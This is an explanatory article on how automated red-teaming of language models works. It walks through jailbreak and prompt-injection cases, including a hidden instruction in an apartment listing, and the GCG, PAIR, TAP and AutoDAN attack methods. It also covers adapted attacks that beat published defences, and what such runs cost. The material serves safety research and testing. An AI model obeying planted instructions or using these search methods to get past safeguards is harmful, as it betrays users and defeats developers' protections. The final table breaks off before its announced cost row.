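# How far automated red-teaming of AI models still depends on human engineers, and why

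## What is automated red-teaming?

Automated red-teaming uses computer programs, often language models themselves, to search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to the 1960s, when the US military ran Cold War simulations to anticipate Soviet threats. Red-teamers still play the adversary to find a system's weak points before a real adversary does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", that looks for flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse.

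Language models need this kind of testing because they accept any text as input. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the training covers only some of the ways to phrase them, and nobody can list the rest. Red-teamers look for the phrasings that the model still answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red-teaming as a process in which testers probe a model for harmful outputs, by hand or by machine, and the developer then updates the model to avoid them.

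*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) classifies red-teaming by who or what writes the inputs. In manual red-teaming, people write them. In automated red-teaming, AI models or templates generate them, and a classifier sometimes grades the results. In a mixed form, people write a first set of prompts and a program expands it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

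A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as write malware or weapons instructions. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) studied a harmless version in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*. They defined an output as unsafe if it contains the word "purple", and tested whether existing defences could keep a model from ever writing it. A user jailbreaks the defended model by wording a question so that it writes "purple" anyway.

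In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting an instruction in something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI assistant to research apartments that meet certain criteria. One landlord has hidden text in a listing that tells the assistant to pick that apartment whatever the user prefers. If the assistant follows the instruction, the user gets a worse recommendation and has no reason to suspect it.

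Testers have to detect the two failures differently. "Purple" is a violation wherever it appears, so a tester only needs to check the reply. A recommendation for an apartment is innocent text, and it counts as a failure only because of what the user wanted and where the instruction came from. Anyone testing for prompt injection therefore has to set up a scenario for the model, with a user, a task and a document that the attacker controls.

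NIST uses "prompt injection" for any attack that exploits the way untrusted text is combined with a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the company that built the application. This definition includes "direct" prompt injection, in which a user types the instruction into the chat, and "indirect" prompt injection, as in the apartment listing. Without an adjective, the term usually means the indirect kind.

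### The parts of an attack and the attack success rate

The target model is the model or system under test. A behaviour is the specified forbidden act that an attack tries to elicit, here writing "purple". A test case is one input that an attack method produces for one behaviour, and a query is one request sent to the target. A method may send hundreds of queries to refine a single test case. Many methods use a second language model, the attacker model, to write or revise the inputs. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether the attack succeeded. For the purple behaviour, a one-line program that looks for the word is enough.

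Methods also differ in the access they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the target's weights and gradients and can calculate which changes to an input would make a forbidden reply more likely. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. NIST also recognises intermediate levels of access, and notes that some services that only accept queries return the probabilities of the words along with the words. A developer always has white-box access to its own models, but outside testers of a commercial model usually do not.

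The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, or ASR: the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks, define it by a formula that reduces to this:

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y)

Here x_1 to x_N are the test cases, f(x_i) is the target's reply to x_i, and y is the behaviour. The function c is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the fraction of test cases for which c returns 1.

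Suppose an attacker model writes ten questions meant to draw out the word "purple", and three of the replies contain it. A judge that checks for the word returns 1 for those three replies and 0 for the other seven, so the ASR is 3/10, or 30%. Now suppose one of those seven replies avoids the word but describes a colour midway between red and blue. (One of the models that Kim and colleagues trained to avoid "purple" answered this way.) The word check still returns 0, but a judge that checks whether the reply conveys the colour would return 1, and the ASR would rise to 40% with the same target and questions.

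Real judges disagree in the same way. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that 66 of 76 red-teaming papers report an ASR. They then ran eight judges from that literature on the same replies from two models. For one attack, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge.

The success rate also depends on whether researchers count test cases or behaviours. If five of the ten questions had targeted one behaviour and five another, and all three successes had involved the first, the attack would have succeeded in 30% of test cases and on half of the behaviours. Both figures are correct, and studies report both kinds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of success rates that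 do not measure the same thing.

Even with the judge and the denominator fixed, an ASR depends on both the method and the target. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models until none of them wrote "purple" in reply to any of 285 ordinary test questions, an ASR of zero. They then used a search program with white-box access to find text to add to the questions, and the ASR rose to at least 96.5% on all three models, though the models themselves had not changed. A low ASR may therefore mean that the target is robust, or only that the search for attacks was weak.

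### The loop, and who designs it

Most automated methods run some version of the same loop. A program proposes one or more inputs, sends them to the target and scores the responses. It uses the best-scoring inputs to update its next proposals, and repeats until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu et al., 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, describes such methods as search problems with three components. The state space is the set of inputs the program may try, such as whole prompts or only endings for a fixed prompt. The search goal is what the program tries to achieve, and the search operation is how it gets from one attempt to the next.

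A judge's yes-or-no verdict can't guide a search at the start, when every attempt fails and gets the same verdict. Methods therefore often use a score function, which gives a number or other feedback that can improve before an attack succeeds. The score might be a classifier's confidence that a reply is harmful, or the probability that the reply will open with a particular word. In the purple experiments, the search tried to make the reply begin with "Purple", although the word would have counted as a success anywhere in the reply. Lin and colleagues call such a substitute target a proxy goal. It makes the search faster, but a better score need not mean a more successful attack. They note that the link between success and one common proxy, making the prompt more convoluted to hide its intent, varies considerably from one target to another.

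Once all this is in place, a machine can run the loop alone, though a method called "automated" can still need a good deal of skilled labour before and after the run. NIST describes a form with an attacker model, a target and a judge that requires only query access to each, and in which "no human intervention is required" to refine a candidate jailbreak. But people have to choose the behaviours, decide what the attacker model may write, pick the score function and the judge, and set the number of rounds. Afterwards, they have to read the successful attacks and decide whether they matter. Ahmad and colleagues list choices that come before any of these, such as which areas to test, which threats to consider and which version of the model to give the testers. OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, works toward its goal by itself, but within scenarios that specify what it controls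 and what counts as success (OpenAI's *GPT‑Red*, 2026).

### From crowdworkers to attacker models

Manual red-teaming of language models reached a large scale in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers and collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers did not define "harmful", so the workers relied on their own understanding of the task both to attack the model and to judge the results.

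Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. If every conversation had earned that rate, the wages alone would have come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. The exercise allowed researchers to compare kinds of safety training. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies as the training signal, became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend.

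A few months earlier, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had described an early attempt to automate the attacker's role. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher wrote questions for a chatbot built on the same model, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. The attacker model wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction, far more than any group of paid testers had written, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

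That first run only generated and filtered questions. The researchers then fed the results back to the attacker model in several ways, of which reinforcement learning was the most effective. It rewarded the attacker model for questions that drew offensive replies, and in its most aggressive setting more than 40% of the questions did so. But 78% of the questions from that setting contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. A penalty for departing too far from the original model's way of writing kept the questions more varied but made them less effective. The researchers set the trade-off between variety and success.

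Perez and colleagues also wrote the attacker model's instruction, which they said usually took a few minutes of trial and error for a new behaviour, and required valid test cases to contain a question mark. They trained the judge on an existing set of conversations in which paid people had tried to provoke chatbots, so automated red-teaming relied on human red-teaming from the start. They warned that a biased judge could miss whole classes of failure, and offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

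In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that companies "currently rely on manual red teaming", which scales poorly because people cannot explore the full range of situations that a model might encounter. By November of that year, Ahmad and colleagues reported that OpenAI had used manual, automated and mixed methods, each informing the others, so the claim about companies did not hold for all of them. OpenAI still cited the poor scaling of manual red-teaming in July 2026 as a reason for building GPT-Red.

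Machines have been able to write attacks, send them and sort the replies since 2022. It is less clear which of the remaining tasks still need a person, and why. Automated search may cost too much to run as widely as testers would like, or its methods may be too crude to work without constant adjustment. Or people may keep doing some of the work, such as deciding what counts as harm, however cheap and capable the search becomes.

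## How do the main attack methods search, and what do engineers supply by hand?

The main automated attacks fall into three families, according to how the program gets from one attempt to the next. Gradient-guided methods use the target model's weights to work out which pieces of a prompt to swap. Attacker-model methods have a second language model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Evolutionary methods alter and combine a population of prompts and keep the ones that score best. Engineers supply different parts by hand in each family.

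### Why image attacks were easier to automate

Researchers automated attacks on image classifiers years before chatbots became a target. The attacker starts with an image x that a classifier f labels correctly, and looks for a change δ, too small for a person to notice, that alters the label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). An image is a grid of numbers, each of which can go up or down by a tiny amount. In projected gradient descent, a standard method, a program calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. It shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats. Because each shift is small, the calculation stays fairly accurate. To check for success, the program only has to compare two labels.

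Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, treat this as an exception in the history of security. People find most new attacks on computer systems through ingenuity, with software as an aid, and programs take over only where an attack reduces to a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Against image classifiers, though, cheap algorithms broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then approached language models as if they posed the same problem, and built automated attacks to match. The results disappointed. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that existing attacks on language models were slow and expensive, needed "extensive hyperparameter tuning" and routinely did worse than expert humans. (Hyperparameters are settings that a person fixes before a run, such as the number of steps.)

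Text is harder to search than images because a program cannot change it by tiny amounts, as it can when it makes a pixel slightly brighter. A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and a program can replace one token with another but cannot move partway between them.

Inside a language model, every token becomes a list of continuous numbers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that breaking the model was "a relatively trivial process" when an attack could adjust those numbers directly, as it would adjust an image's pixels. In that sense, the models were not much more robust than image classifiers. The hard part was finding an attack that someone could type, because public chatbots accept only text and the adjusted numbers usually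 match no real token.

Nor does a chatbot's reply come with a label to compare, so an attack on text also needs a judge.

### GCG: swapping tokens with gradients as a guide

Zou and colleagues' own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, is the best-known attempt to use gradients on text anyway. It leaves the harmful request as it stands and adds a short string of tokens, a suffix, to the end. The program searches for a suffix that minimises a loss:

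L(x) = −log p(t | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and t is the target string, the text the attacker wants the reply to begin with. p(t | x) is the probability that the model begins its reply with exactly t. As this probability rises from one in a thousand to one half, the loss falls from about 6.9 to about 0.7. GCG uses this loss as its score function.

An engineer writes the target string. In GCG, it is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it, on the theory that a model that starts by agreeing will usually continue. Zou and colleagues also considered targeting a complete harmful answer or just an agreeable first word. The complete answer would tie the search to one of many acceptable wordings, and the single word would be too loose because a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless.

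Each step of the search then runs as follows:

1. The program calculates the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix, which usually has 20 tokens. This yields, for every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how the loss would change if that token took that position.
2. For each position it lists the 256 tokens with the most promising estimates, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random, makes each swap in a separate copy of the prompt, and runs the model on every copy to get the true loss.
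4. It keeps the copy with the lowest loss and starts again from there. The standard run has 500 steps.

The third step is needed because the gradient estimates are poor. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, while a swap replaces a whole token. The gradient can narrow thousands of tokens to a plausible shortlist, but the swaps must be tested to find out which one helps.

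Researchers arrived at this design by trial over several generations. An early method, HotFlip, simply made the swap with the best gradient. AutoPrompt tested several candidates, but only for one position at a time. GCG spreads the same number of tests across all positions. In tests that required the target to output an exact harmful string, this seemingly minor change raised the success rate from 25% to 88% on Vicuna, an open chatbot, and from 3% to 57% on Meta's Llama 2. Two methods that optimised continuous numbers and then converted them to tokens scored zero on both models. A person had to turn AutoPrompt into GCG, because neither program can redesign its own search.

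The researchers also intervened in smaller ways. To find one suffix that worked for many requests, they added the requests one at a time, because starting with all of them gave worse results. When suffixes developed on open models failed against GPT-3.5, one researcher reworded the requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked.

Engineers also had to write the test for success. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contains none of 29 listed phrases. Most are apologies and refusals, but the list also includes "Hello!" and "OpenAI", which someone presumably added after reading replies that the other phrases missed.

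### PAIR and TAP: a language model as the attacker

GCG needs white-box access, and most of its suffixes read as gibberish, so a filter that rejects improbable text can block them. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which avoids both problems by having a language model write the attacks in ordinary prose.

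The attacker model receives a long instruction that describes the behaviour to elicit and how to elicit it. It writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply exhibits the behaviour. If not, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the judge's score to the attacker model's conversation. The attacker model then writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier attempts.

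PAIR normally runs 30 of these conversations in parallel and stops each after three attempts, so it sends at most 90 queries per behaviour. Chao and colleagues chose many short conversations because most successes came on the first or second attempt. Longer conversations brought diminishing returns, and beyond 50 attempts the success rate dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. Much of PAIR's strength therefore comes from trying many openings, despite the method's emphasis on refinement.

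Those openings depend heavily on the instruction. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions of it, based on role-playing, logical appeal and endorsement by an authority, each with examples and explanations of why they might work. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which proposes a simpler attack, calls these instructions "highly sophisticated and complex". The role-playing version alone could elicit 82 of the 88 behaviours that PAIR elicited from Vicuna. In a separate test, deleting the example attacks lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%.

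The attacker model also mattered. Replacing the open model Mixtral with GPT-3.5 cut the success rate from 88% to 69%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's own safety training. PAIR did badly against targets with heavy safety training whatever the instruction, succeeding 4% of the time on Llama 2 and never on Claude 2. Chao and colleagues wrote that such models "may require greater manual involvement", such as rewriting the instructions or retuning the settings.

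*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) keeps PAIR's basic arrangement but changes the search. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes four variations of each current prompt. An evaluator model discards the variations that no longer make the original request. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator rates each reply from 1 to 10. The search ends if a reply scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, meaning a search that carries a fixed number of the best candidates forward.

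Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method with one part removed at a time, using 50 harmful requests and GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests. With only one variation per prompt, the rate fell to 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to compensate. Removing the off-topic check instead lowered the rate from 84% to 72% and raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 55.4. Without that check, off-topic prompts could fill all ten places for surviving prompts, leaving no room for useful ones.

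The same team also varied the parts that an engineer supplies. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator cut the success rate from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 repeatedly judged failed attempts successful, which stopped the search after about four queries. When GPT-4 gave only a yes or no instead of a rating from 1 to 10, the rate was 86%, or one more success in 50 requests. Removing the detailed examples from the attacker model's instruction, which still recommended some general strategies, lowered the rate only to 82%, but the search needed about 50% more queries. At least on this target, the choice of evaluator affected the success rate far more than the detailed examples, which mainly reduced the number of queries.

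### AutoDAN and evolutionary search

Evolutionary methods score a population of candidates for "fitness", create variations of the fitter ones, and repeat this over many generations. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to jailbreaks. It starts with a handwritten prompt from a family that chatbot users had shared online. A language model rewrites this prompt in many slightly different ways to create the first population.

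AutoDAN measures fitness with GCG's loss, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. This means that it too needs the target's probabilities for an agreeing opening. In each generation the best prompts pass through unchanged. The program draws parents for the remaining places at random, with better prompts more likely to be chosen. If S_i is the fitness of prompt i, its probability of selection is:

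P_i = exp(S_i) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Pairs of parent prompts then swap sentences, and a language model rewords some of the resulting prompts. AutoDAN also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, and replaces near-synonyms elsewhere with high-scoring words. The search ends when the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the search reaches its maximum number of generations.

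An experiment on Llama 2 separates the human contribution from the machine's. The handwritten jailbreak, used unchanged, succeeded on 2.3% of requests. A basic evolutionary search reached 27.3% when it started from a plainer prompt, which the researchers had also supplied, and 41.5% when it started from the handwritten jailbreak. Adding rewording by a language model and the word-level search raised the figure to 60.8%. The search therefore made a nearly useless prompt effective, but it succeeded more often when people had given it a better starting prompt.

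AutoDAN did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to vanishing gradients, where the training signal becomes too weak for a neural network to learn from. If every prompt in a population does about equally badly, selection can't improve the population because no prompt is clearly better than the rest.

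A search guided by a single harmfulness score can also select the same effective family of attacks over and over, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. MAP-Elites, an algorithm from 2015, deals with this by keeping the best candidate in each of several categories. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses the algorithm to generate training problems rather than attacks, describes the procedure. The program takes an item from its archive, alters it, scores the result and assigns it to a category, or cell. The new item enters the archive only if that cell is empty or the new item scores higher than the current one. A mediocre item in a neglected category therefore survives, even when items in other categories score far higher.

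*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming, using a grid of stored prompts whose axes could be, for instance, risk category and attack style. Ten of each would give 100 cells. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes the method, explains that stored prompts make good starting points because one that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell, writes a version of the prompt to suit that cell, and compares the target's replies to the new prompt and the one already there.

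People choose the features and categories that make up the grid, and these stay fixed throughout a run, which *Rainbow Teaming* lists as its first limitation. Later versions mostly kept the grid and changed other things. *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores several prompts per cell and starts with 100 from existing benchmarks, but it adapted its risk categories from a published safety taxonomy. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a similar grid to test agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), where the harm lies in a sequence of actions. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves labelled strategies instead of wording, which makes the results easier for defenders to read but leaves fewer possibilities to explore. *Incremental Speciation* drops the grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

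Nasr and colleagues used MAP-Elites in their own evolutionary search, mostly to attack prompt-injection defences. Each round, a language model proposes eight new injections, given earlier attempts with their scores and the target's responses. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The MAP-Elites grid sorts candidates by length and diversity, so it requires no list of attack styles.

### The parts supplied by hand

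The following table shows what people provide for five of these methods before a run begins.

| Part | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Nasr and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An agreeing opening for each request | The behaviour, with a suggested opening | Same as PAIR | An agreeing opening for each request | The actions the agent should be tricked into |
| Starting prompt | The request and an arbitrary suffix | The request | The request | A handwritten jailbreak | A pool of candidate injections |
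| Instructions to a language model | None | Three detailed templates | One detailed template | Directions for rewording | Drafted by a model, then edited by hand |
| Score | Loss on the target string | A judge's verdict | A rating from 1 to 10 and an off-topic check | Probability of the target string | A rating from 1 to 10 and written feedback |
| Main settings | 20 tokens, 256 options per position, 512 tests per step | 30 conversations | 4 variations, 10 survivors | Population size, rates of crossover and mutation | 8 candidates per round, layout of the grid |
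| Stopping rule | 500 steps | Success or 3 attempts per conversation | A rating of 10 or 10 rounds | No refusal phrase, or last generation | Success or 800 queries |

Engineers don't have to redo all of these parts each time. Mehrotra and colleagues reused PAIR's detailed instruction for TAP's attacker model and ran TAP with the same settings against nine targets. *Baseline Defenses* likewise reused GCG's default settings. Once somebody has designed a method, other people can run it more or less as it is, and it will work on many models. When it doesn't work, engineers have to adjust it by hand. TAP's standard settings had a 98% success rate on Vicuna but 4% on Llama 2, and the program had no way to change them after the failure.

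### Why the searches are crude

The methods are crude partly because they optimise a proxy. GCG's loss rewards an agreeing opening, but a model can agree and then say nothing harmful. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on open models, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, while success against other models rose during the first half of the run and then declined. The last few hundred steps therefore improved the score but made the attack less useful. In the worst case, this becomes reward hacking, where a program raises the score without achieving anything the score was meant to measure.

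The range of strategies is also fixed in advance. GCG can choose any 20 tokens but cannot rewrite the request that precedes them. PAIR sends the target one self-contained prompt at a time, so it cannot find an attack that needs several turns of conversation. In *TreeTeaming*, Li, Li and Shao (2026) similarly criticize earlier attacks on models that read both images and text, because those attacks could make a known strategy more effective but could not find a new one.

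Progress is erratic even within that range. A search that improves a prompt step by step relies on similar prompts having similar effects, but they often don't, and small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. The same change can also help against one model and hurt against another. When Zou and colleagues joined three GCG suffixes into one, the success rate rose from 47.4% to 79.6% against GPT-3.5 but fell from 29.1% to 24.2% against GPT-4. GPT-4 tended to treat the longer input as unclear and ask what the user meant.

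Finally, failed attempts give little information, because a flat refusal looks the same however close the prompt came to working. Nasr and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no score would reduce their search to random guessing. This seems to contradict the TAP experiment, where a yes-or-no score did as well as a rating, but TAP's attacker model could also read the target's replies, and a reply that hedges or partly answers gives more information than a number. That may be why Nasr and colleagues give their model written feedback along with the ratings.

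In *TreeTeaming*, one language model classifies why each attempt failed, for example because the target refused outright or its answer was not harmful enough. A second model uses the most common reason to determine how to improve a strategy, and creates a new strategy when no existing one looks worth pursuing. The system builds a tree of strategies from a single example, and it reached an average success rate of 89.5% across 12 models.

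In this method, a program invents the strategies instead of taking them from a handwritten list, but engineers still write the rules it follows. Li and colleagues chose the success rates at which a strategy deserved more work, allowed two rounds of improvement for each strategy, capped the total at 15 strategies, and provided 11 tools for creating and editing images.

### Fitting the attack to the defence

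Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each the method they thought most likely to work. They used evolutionary search and a human contest against the eight defences they tested on agents, and trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning for the other four. They also used GCG, a gradient-based attack, on only one defence, because they consider such attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend searching in ordinary text.

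The researchers then adapted the attacks. For the two jailbreak defences, the score combined the probability of a target string with the verdict of a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark. For a defence that relies on a secret key, the score had two terms, and the researchers weighted the second 1.5 times as heavily as the first. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, they gave the attacker model the section of each paper that explained how the defence worked. They also checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

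The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority of them. Knowing a defence's design can help the attacker. Against MELON, a defence for agents, the evolutionary search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the design and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues' complaint about tuning applies well to gradient-based methods but less well to their own evolutionary search. Besides GCG's steps and batches, they cite an attack called COLD, whose users have to balance three loss terms and set a batch size, a step size and a schedule for adding noise. They did not adjust the evolutionary search's settings after choosing it, and they doubted that the exact algorithm made much difference. The search still succeeded more than 80% of the time on most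 pairings of model and defence. They used their expertise to choose the method, decide how to score it, edit the instructions and check the results.

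## What does an automated attack cost to run?

Engineers' work is only part of the price of an automated attack. Somebody also has to pay for the computing, and that bill grows with every new behaviour and every new target. A rough formula for the total is:

Total cost = B × M × A × (c_a + c_t + c_j) + D + E

B is the number of behaviours, M is the number of target models, and A is the average number of attempts at each behaviour on each target. The brackets contain the costs of the attacker, the target and the judge for one attempt. D is the cost of developing the method, including any training of an attacker model. E is the cost of the engineers who set up the tests and check the results.

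The first term is a product, so it grows fast. Testing 400 behaviours on ten models with 20 attempts each takes 80,000 attempts, which would cost $800 at one cent each. A team pays D only once, so the amortised cost, which spreads D over all later tests, falls as the method is used more.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the compute figures in brackets by counting arithmetic operations. Running a language model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model processing 250 tokens therefore takes about 4 trillion. The simplest attack in the study puts the request into a ready-made template, so it only has to run the target and the judge. PAIR also runs an attacker model, which rewrites the prompt after each failure. GCG, which uses gradients to search for a suffix, has no attacker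 model but runs the target many times per step. In this study's version, each step takes the equivalent of 131 runs of the target before the target writes any reply. The judge also uses considerable compute, since it read about 2,000 tokens per attempt, while the target wrote between 180 and 320.

The researchers then measured how much computing each attack needed to succeed on half of the behaviours. Against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per behaviour, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. Against the half-billion-parameter version, the figures were 20, 16 and 8 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as much computing against the larger model, while the templates needed less than three times as much. But these runs stopped after ten steps, so the GCG figures cover only the start of a standard search.

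### Why robust targets cost more to test

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average for one success, at a cost of c/p. At ten cents per attempt, a success costs an average of 20 cents if half of the attempts work and $5 if one in 50 does. For a search that stops at its first success, c is the average cost of a whole search and p is the share of searches that succeed.

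Robust targets raise the cost of a successful attack because they lower p and make each search longer. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave automated attacks the same limit of 100 queries per behaviour. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP succeeded on 91.5% of behaviours and used 16.2 queries on average, or about 18 queries per success. Against the more resistant of two open models from OpenAI, it succeeded on 22.5% and used 85.7 queries on average, or 381 per success. The success rate was a quarter as high, but the number of queries per success was 21 times as high, because a failed search uses all 100 queries while a successful one stops early.

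Making a model safer makes the next round of testing more expensive. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assess the whole conversation for signs of manipulation before it answers. The average success rate across seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. Even if each attempt cost the same to run, each success would cost about five times as much.

Published query counts can understate the cost of an attack by leaving out failures. Nasr and colleagues report that their evolutionary search needed a median of 58 queries to first succeed against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but that median covers only the 75% of scenarios in which the search succeeded. If each failed scenario used its full allowance of 800 queries, the failures added about 267 queries per success.

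### The cost of a GCG suffix

A standard GCG run, with 500 steps of 512 candidates, makes 256,000 evaluations to produce one short suffix. Each evaluation takes less time than an ordinary query, because the program only calculates the probability of a fixed opening and can process many candidates together. Even so, Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2024 that GCG took 20 minutes per test case on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, when the target had 7 billion parameters. At that speed, one test case for each of the 400 text behaviours in HarmBench would take about 133 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Ten targets of that size would take more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

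Those figures come from the hardware and methods of 2023 and 2024, but later timings don't show a steady fall. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, gives roughly two hours per prompt for the default settings on a cluster of A100 and A6000 chips. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, measured about six minutes per prompt on a 13-billion-parameter model. If each search occupied one chip, HarmBench's 400 behaviours would take about 41 GPU-hours at the faster speed and 800 at the slower. The researchers used different models, machines and code, so the gap doesn't show how much each matters.

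Changes to the algorithm have had clearer effects. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes tokens that contribute little to the suffix, which cuts running time by about 17%. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) compares ordinary GCG with a "soft" version, which adjusts continuous scores for the tokens instead of testing one swap after another. On the same hardware, the soft version took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for ordinary GCG. It also had a higher success rate, although one target model was so small that it became incoherent under attack, so the score on that model is hard to interpret.

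Rajput and Subramanyam cut the time per prompt much further, to 0.04 seconds, by training a small network to generate suffixes. But the network learned from 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had generated with GCG and released. At 20 minutes each, those would have taken 562 GPU-hours, though the true figure is probably lower because two of the three models used to produce them had far fewer than 7 billion parameters. The method moves most of the computing from each attempt to development, and in this case other researchers had already done that computing.

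### What complete runs cost in 2026

Methods that write attacks in ordinary language avoid GCG's thousands of evaluations, but they need several models running. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one such system, built at the bank Capital One. The system draws on a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the internet. A small neural network picks a promising combination, an attacker model turns it into a prompt, and a judge rates the target's reply. The network uses that rating to improve its later choices.

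A run of 10,000 attempts took 10 to 12 hours with three language models loaded. The system used seven GPUs, four of them for the attacker model, when the target had 7 billion parameters, and ten GPUs when the target had 70 billion. A run therefore used 70 to 120 GPU-hours, or 25 to 43 GPU-seconds per attempt.

In the same experiments, choosing attacks better reduced the GPU time needed per success. Against Llama 3 70B, the system's most aggressive setting produced 4,500 successes, at 80 to 96 GPU-seconds each. An earlier method that combined requests and tactics at random took about as long but produced 876, at around 400 GPU-seconds each. The aggressive setting concentrated on a narrower range of requests, so some of its extra successes resembled one another. A more exploratory setting kept the variety of the random method and produced 1,552 successes.

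Few studies compare the cost of different kinds of attack under the same conditions. Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers did so in *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, a paper for the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium SBSeg 2026. They ran three methods against Llama 3.1 8B on 18 behaviours from HarmBench, with a limit of 500 iterations per behaviour. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG that also steers the target's attention towards the suffix. GPTFuzzer uses a language model to alter jailbreak templates that people wrote. PAPILLON also uses a language model to alter templates, but it starts without any and tailors each one to a single behaviour.

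The last row of the table adds an estimate of the full computing cost, assuming the GPU rents for $3 an hour.

| | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes, out of 18 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Running time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Queries to the target | Not reported | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Fees for outside models | None | $0.47 | $2.70 |
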